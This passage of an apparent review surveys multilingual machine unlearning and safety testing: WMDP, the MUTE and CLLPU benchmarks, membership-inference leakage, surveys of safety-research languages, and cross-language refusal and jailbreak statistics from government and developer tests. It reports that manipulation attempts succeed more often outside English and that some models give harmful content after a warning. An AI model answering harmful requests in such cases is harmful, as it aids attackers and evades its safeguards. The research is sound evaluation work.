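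Li and colleagues wrote WMDP's questions about knowledge that precedes, resembles or forms part of the most dangerous information, because publishing that information itself would help the people the benchmark is meant to hinder. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan.

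The first half of that argument becomes weaker in translation. A model may score poorly in Swahili because it can't follow a technical question in Swahili, and still explain the procedure when the same user asks in English. A test in several languages would therefore have to measure the scores before unlearning too. With four options, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25, so a rough measure of what remains is

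$$\text{share left}=\frac{a_{\text{after}}-0.25}{a_{\text{before}}-0.25}$$

where $a$ is accuracy. Suppose removal in English lowers accuracy from 65 to 30 per cent in English and from 35 to 30 per cent in Swahili. The final scores are the same, but 12.5 per cent of the advantage over guessing remains in English and 50 per cent in Swahili. Even this measure is imperfect, because a model with only harmless knowledge of biology would still beat guessing on some questions.

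A limited search found no published trial of RMU on WMDP in languages other than English, though one may exist. The closest substitute is the MUTE study, in which Li and colleagues used school chemistry as a stand-in for dangerous chemistry. Applying RMU at a middle layer eliminated nearly all correct answers in the seven test languages, including four held out of unlearning.

That is encouraging, but the scores suggest that the knowledge was not cleanly removed. The exam questions also have four options, so a model that had only lost its knowledge of chemistry would still guess right about a quarter of the time. Average accuracy was 1 per cent. The model had probably stopped choosing properly among the options when given a chemistry question. This might be acceptable for dangerous content, but it is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

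The study also can't show whether unlearning preserved the model's knowledge of history and law in Hindi, because the model answered only 23 per cent of those questions correctly beforehand, no better than guessing. Dangerous knowledge from pretraining would be spread less evenly across languages than the exam material, and often mixed with ordinary science that the model should keep. Running a translated version of WMDP itself would test these harder conditions, provided the translators kept the hazardous material secure.

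### Removing content from one language only

Some information should be removed in every language, such as a home address that a person has asked a company to delete, or instructions for making a weapon. Sometimes the problem exists in only one language. A phrase may be an insult in Thai and harmless in other languages, or a mistranslation may have caused the model to get a fact wrong only in Thai. The developer would then want to change the model's behavior only in Thai.

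Shao and colleagues built their benchmark, CLLPU, to test both removal from every language, which they call "common-goal forgetting", and removal from one language, which they call "language-conditioned forgetting". For language-conditioned forgetting, they assigned each topic a language on legal, cultural, public-safety, diplomatic or similar grounds. The legal grounds are the least convincing, because languages don't match national borders. Removing something only in German to satisfy a German court would also affect users in Austria, and people in Germany could still ask in English.

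The benchmark covers Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Spanish, Swahili and Thai. All its topics became public after the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so they are unlikely to be in the model's pretraining data. The content is real, but researchers must first train the model on it, as they do with the invented authors in TOFU.

Shao and colleagues paired each topic to be removed with a similar one that the model should keep. For example, they paired the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics with the closing ceremony. Within each pair of topics, they matched facts of the same kind, such as two dates or two performers. This gave 500 pairs of facts for testing removal from every language and 300 for testing removal from one. With reworded versions and extra facts for privacy tests, the benchmark contains 72,000 questions and answers.

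They tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, plus versions of the last two with BalDRO, which concentrates on the facts that are hardest to remove. BalDRO replaces the average of the forget losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_B$ in a batch with

$$\beta\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{\ell_i/\beta}\right)$$

For losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2. With β = 2, this formula gives 2.24, because the larger loss counts for more.

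The table shows the results of trying to unlearn in one language only. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1. A successful method would lower the first column of scores and leave the other three high.

| Method | Target facts, removal language | Target facts, other languages | Neighbouring facts, removal language | Neighbouring facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
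| Before unlearning | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Gradient difference | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| SimNPO | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| BalDRO-NPO | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| BalDRO-SimNPO | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

Every method failed because it almost erased the target facts from the languages that should have kept them. NPO, SimNPO and their BalDRO versions preserved most neighbouring facts in the removal language but lost more than half of them elsewhere. When NPO was used to remove facts in Arabic, neighbouring facts scored 0.60 in Arabic and 0.03 in the other languages. These methods therefore also damaged knowledge in the other languages that they were not meant to remove in any language.

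Removal in English was much more precise. Shao and colleagues had a language model judge the answers from these runs. With BalDRO-NPO, the score for the target facts fell from 0.85 to 0.08 in the nine other languages, while the score for neighbouring facts stayed at 0.79. General damage can't explain that result. The removal transferred selectively from English to the other languages, which would have been close to ideal if the aim had been to remove the facts in every language.

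The training data may explain why no method kept the removal within one language. All the examples in a run were in the removal language, so the objective didn't reward the model for keeping the target facts in the other nine. A fairer test would add those facts, in those languages, to the retain set. The results show that these methods don't confine removal to one language by default, but not whether better training data would help. Another candidate for confining removal is UNLEARN, which Lizzo and Heck used to delete only the directions specific to one language, but Shao and colleagues didn't test it.

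When the aim was removal from every language, scores on neighbouring facts again fell most outside the removal language. With NPO, they fell from 0.76 to 0.74 in the removal language, but to 0.39 in the others. Gradient ascent in English or Japanese brought scores on the target facts close to zero in every language, while gradient ascent in Arabic left an average of 0.22 in the other languages. The reference model scores 0.21, so on average the Arabic runs came closer to the proper target than the English ones, although Shao and colleagues present the difference as a sign of uneven transfer.

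Removing too much also made the removed facts detectable. Shao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use the model's likelihoods to tell removed facts from facts it was never trained on. A score of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than chance. The reference model scored 0.46 and the NPO model 0.20, because the NPO model tended to assign lower likelihoods to removed facts than to unseen ones. An attacker who noticed this could reverse the ranking and correctly identify the removed fact in 80 per cent of pairs containing one removed and one unseen fact.

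Accuracy on a general reading test did not reliably show how much related knowledge a model had lost. When the aim was removal from one language, gradient ascent destroyed nearly all the neighbouring facts but lowered accuracy on the Belebele reading test only from 81 to 79 per cent. When the aim was removal from every language, by contrast, NPO kept most neighbouring facts in the removal language, but average reading accuracy across the ten languages fell to 57 per cent.

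## Reviews of the research and tests of deployed models

Most unlearning experiments so far have used open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers tested them without the protections that companies usually add to models they offer to the public. These protections include a system prompt (written instructions that the model receives before every conversation), classifiers that block some requests and answers, and monitoring. Tests of such products mostly measure how often they refuse harmful requests, rather than whether a model has lost a piece of knowledge. These tests are still relevant to unlearning, because a developer who checks in many languages whether knowledge was removed will face the same problems with translation, scoring and averages.

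### Which languages safety researchers study

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) counts the languages in safety papers published from 2020 to 2024. Yong and co-author Bach had also worked on the experiment that reduced toxic language in 17 languages. The team searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which they expected to cover more languages than general machine-learning conferences do, and kept papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They found nearly 300 papers and dropped 28 per cent as off-topic.

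They then recorded each paper's topic and languages by hand. If a paper didn't name its language, they inferred it from the datasets. To check the labels, four pairs of annotators each labelled a shared set of 20 papers. Average kappa was at least 0.80 on every yes-or-no or topic question.

| Year | English only | Another language, or several | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
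| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Yong and colleagues conclude that the gap is widening. It grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but the field also grew about twentyfold and kept roughly the same proportions. The English-only share barely changed between 2023 and 2024, and the earlier years have too few papers to show a trend.

English appears almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Smaller languages mostly appear in long lists of languages. Afrikaans, for example, is in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers never name the language studied, but every paper on other languages does.

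The review puts unlearning under privacy, where it found almost no multilingual work. But its search would miss an unlearning paper whose abstract mentions privacy or copyright without using the word "safety". The search also stops at 2024, before most multilingual unlearning studies came out.

Yong and colleagues also recalculated the results of an earlier ten-language test to show that an average can hide a low score in one language. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, scored 69 out of 100 for harmlessness on average but 18 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2, 86 to 82, but a lower score in its worst language, 63 to 70. The models are old, but averaging an unlearning result over languages can hide a leak in the same way.

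### A joint test by eight countries and the EU

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a larger test for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The test covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. It was run jointly by AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

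The English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to make a model break its rules. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, though they translated only part of the set into some languages. A language model rated every answer as acceptable or not. People then rated the answers, and their ratings replaced the model's where the two differed.

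On average, 85 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 74 per cent of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, and all stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. Attempts to manipulate the models worked best in languages other than English. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Comparing English with the best-scoring language exaggerates the gap, but the result still counts against assuming that English is the safe case.

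The human ratings also show how well an automatic judge agrees with people in each language, which none of the unlearning studies reports. The judge and the human raters disagreed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu, 10.6 per cent in Mandarin and 8.3 per cent in French. In four of the ten languages they disagreed on no more than 5 per cent. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. Judging answers about removed facts is simpler, because the judge compares each answer with a reference, but its error rate in English is probably still a poor guide to its error rate in Japanese.

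In every language except English and French, the raters saw some answers that mixed languages, even though nobody had applied unlearning to these models for the test. A developer who finds mixed languages after unlearning therefore needs a measurement from before it to tell whether unlearning was the cause. A scorer that looks only for the private fact can also mistake nonsense for forgetting. It would have recorded no leak when one model, asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent, invented a film career for him and then switched to English to discuss an American actress.

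Vij and colleagues used only one run per language and few raters, and both models are well behind the systems companies now sell.

### When English is the weakest language

Commercial models don't all follow the expected pattern either. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families in 61 configurations, each combining a model with a setting for how random its answers are. The researchers sent each configuration 315 harmful requests in ten languages, repeated each request ten times, and collected 1.9 million answers in total. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3 to 28.1 per cent.

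In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model failed most often in English. The 61 configurations came from only 16 models, so this doesn't mean that a third of models did so. Of the 22, 16 were Grok configurations, 4 were settings of one DeepSeek model, and 2 were Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22 per cent of English requests and 12 per cent of Bengali ones, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. On a second set of requests, the count was again 22, with fewer from Grok and more from GPT, so the effect isn't confined to one company.

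The researchers found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2 per cent of Grok's answers in Bengali, too few to explain why it looked safer in that language.

A plain failure rate can't separate a weak model from a hard request or a bad translation. To pull these apart, they borrowed item response theory, which examiners use to score tests whose questions differ in difficulty:

$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\Bigl(a_i\bigl[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})\bigr]\Bigr)$$

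The first bracket contains the general safety of model $j$ ($\theta_j$) and its advantage or handicap in language $L$ ($\delta_{jL}$). The second bracket adds the difficulty of request $i$ in English ($\beta_i$), the general difficulty of the language ($\gamma_L$) and any extra difficulty of that request in that language ($\tau_{iL}$). The factor $a_i$ sets how sharply the request separates safe models from unsafe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

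Suppose $a=1$, $\theta=2$ and $\beta=0.5$. The chance of a safe answer in English is σ(1.5), or 82 per cent. If the same model's $\theta$ is 0.3 lower in Swahili, the language adds 0.2 to the difficulty and the individual request adds 0.5, the chance falls to σ(0.5), or 62 per cent. Half of the drop from 1.5 to 0.5 comes from that one request, so retraining the model on Swahili in general might fix only part of the problem.

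Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ, but native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values. Answers also varied more between attempts in low-resource languages, which makes single runs less reliable there. Nobody seems to have fitted such a model to unlearning results, where it could help to distinguish facts that survive unlearning in a language from mistranslated questions.

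### What one developer publishes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with the model in July, describes a test covering 16 areas of the company's usage policy in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model responded harmlessly to 96.3 per cent of harmful requests, or 98.5 per cent with the consumer product's system prompt. Each figure combines all seven languages, so it could obscure a poor result in one of them, as Vicuna's average did for Bengali.

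In February, Anthropic had broken down the same kind of test by language for Claude Opus 4.6 and some older models.

| Language | Opus 4.6: harmless responses to harmful requests | Opus 4.6: refusals of harmless requests | Sonnet 4.5: harmless responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.11% | 0.37% | 98.60% |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 1.09% | 98.19% |
| Chinese | 99.64% | 0.56% | 97.34% |
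| French | 99.72% | 0.54% | 98.46% |
| Korean | 99.72% | 0.82% | 97.09% |
| Russian | 99.61% | 0.35% | 98.04% |
| Hindi | 99.78% | 1.06% | 97.92% |

Opus 4.6 handled harmful requests worst in English, where it failed about seven times as often as in Arabic, though still on fewer than one request in a hundred. It also refused three times as many harmless requests in Arabic as in English, so part of its better Arabic score may be general caution. Caution can't explain why it also did better in Russian than in English, because it refused slightly fewer harmless requests in Russian. Sonnet 4.5, an older model from the same company, did best in English.

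The scores are so close to 100 per cent that the test can show only small differences between languages. Anthropic wrote a harder version with 140,000 prompts but ran it only in English.

Anthropic may still be more open than most developers. Yong and colleagues found technical reports for 24 of the leading models on a popular public ranking. Twenty of those models supported many languages, but only five had reports that described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one.

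### Refusal and removal

In September 2026, Anthropic described two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In one test, Mythos 5.1 turned known software flaws into working attacks in 98 per cent of 250 trials. Classifiers block much potentially harmful security work in Fable 5.1, but its weights contain the same knowledge as those of Mythos 5.1.

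The system prompt alone makes a measurable difference. According to Anthropic, the shared model responded harmlessly to 94.7 per cent of harmful requests without a system prompt and to 99.5 per cent with the consumer product's system prompt. That gain of about five percentage points depends on a page of instructions, which someone who obtained the weights could leave out.

For chemical and biological weapons, the Opus 5 card lists real-time classifiers, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, rapid responses to new attacks and protection of the weights against theft. These measures all restrict access to the model's knowledge without deleting any of it. If a model like this refused a dangerous question in English but answered it in Hindi, the most likely explanations would be a classifier that is less accurate in Hindi or refusal training that didn't carry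 over. The failure would not be evidence about whether unlearning works in Hindi.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety can weaken outside English, but that it remains unclear whether the model, the classifiers or both are responsible. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. A product that refuses in every language may do so only because of its classifiers, so a developer who has used unlearning has to switch them off to find out whether the removal worked.

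The Frontier Model Forum says that tests of chemical, biological and cyber knowledge are mostly in English, while some relevant literature is in other languages. An English test can therefore underestimate what a model knows, both before and after unlearning. Because nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests full tests in a few priority languages, basic tests in more, and a minimum standard for the rest. It wants wider coverage when the concern is a deliberate attacker, who can pick any language.

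### Filtering the training data

The main alternative to unlearning is to filter the content out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering held up much better against further training than removing the content afterwards. The Opus 5 card mentions filtering in one sentence, which lists "deduplication and classification" among several data-cleaning methods. It doesn't specify which languages or content the classifiers covered, so an outsider can't tell whether hazardous knowledge was filtered in any language, including Korean.

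An English-centred filter can catch most of the harmful documents in a collection and still miss many of those in other languages. Suppose a collection contains 900 English documents that describe a dangerous procedure and 100 in other languages, and the filter catches 99 per cent of the English ones and 60 per cent of the others. It removes 951 of the 1,000, but 40 of the 49 that remain aren't in English. Lu and Koehn's false-news experiment imitated a filter of this kind.

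The disagreement between the automatic judge and the human raters in the joint test gives some idea of how uneven a filter might be across languages, since the filter, like the judge, has to recognise harmful text. The evidence is only indirect, because the judge rated short answers and a classifier trained to sort documents could do better. Wrongly discarding harmless pages also matters, because losing a few thousand removes a far larger share of a model's Hausa training text than of its English.

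Restricting the training data to English doesn't avoid the problem, because supposedly English collections also contain text in other languages. Yong and colleagues cite this contamination as one reason models can transfer abilities between languages. They suggest using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output, to find problematic documents and compare the effects of different languages. If this worked at scale, a developer planning to unlearn a fact could see which languages it came from instead of guessing from perplexity, and could build the forget set from the documents responsible. Yong and colleagues know of very little work on this so far.

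### Deletion requests

The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and sets no condition about language. A person's address is therefore personal data even if a model gives it only when asked in Polish. If the duty to erase covers what a model has memorised, a check in English alone wouldn't show that the developer had met it. Whether blocking the answer would count as erasure while the address stays in the weights is a separate legal question.

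Copyright is harder to match to a language. In the joint test, the Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but rated the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright in Canada expired at the start of 2016, so the prompt did not test for infringement there. Removing a text from a model in Cantonese removes it for readers in every country, including those where anyone may copy it.
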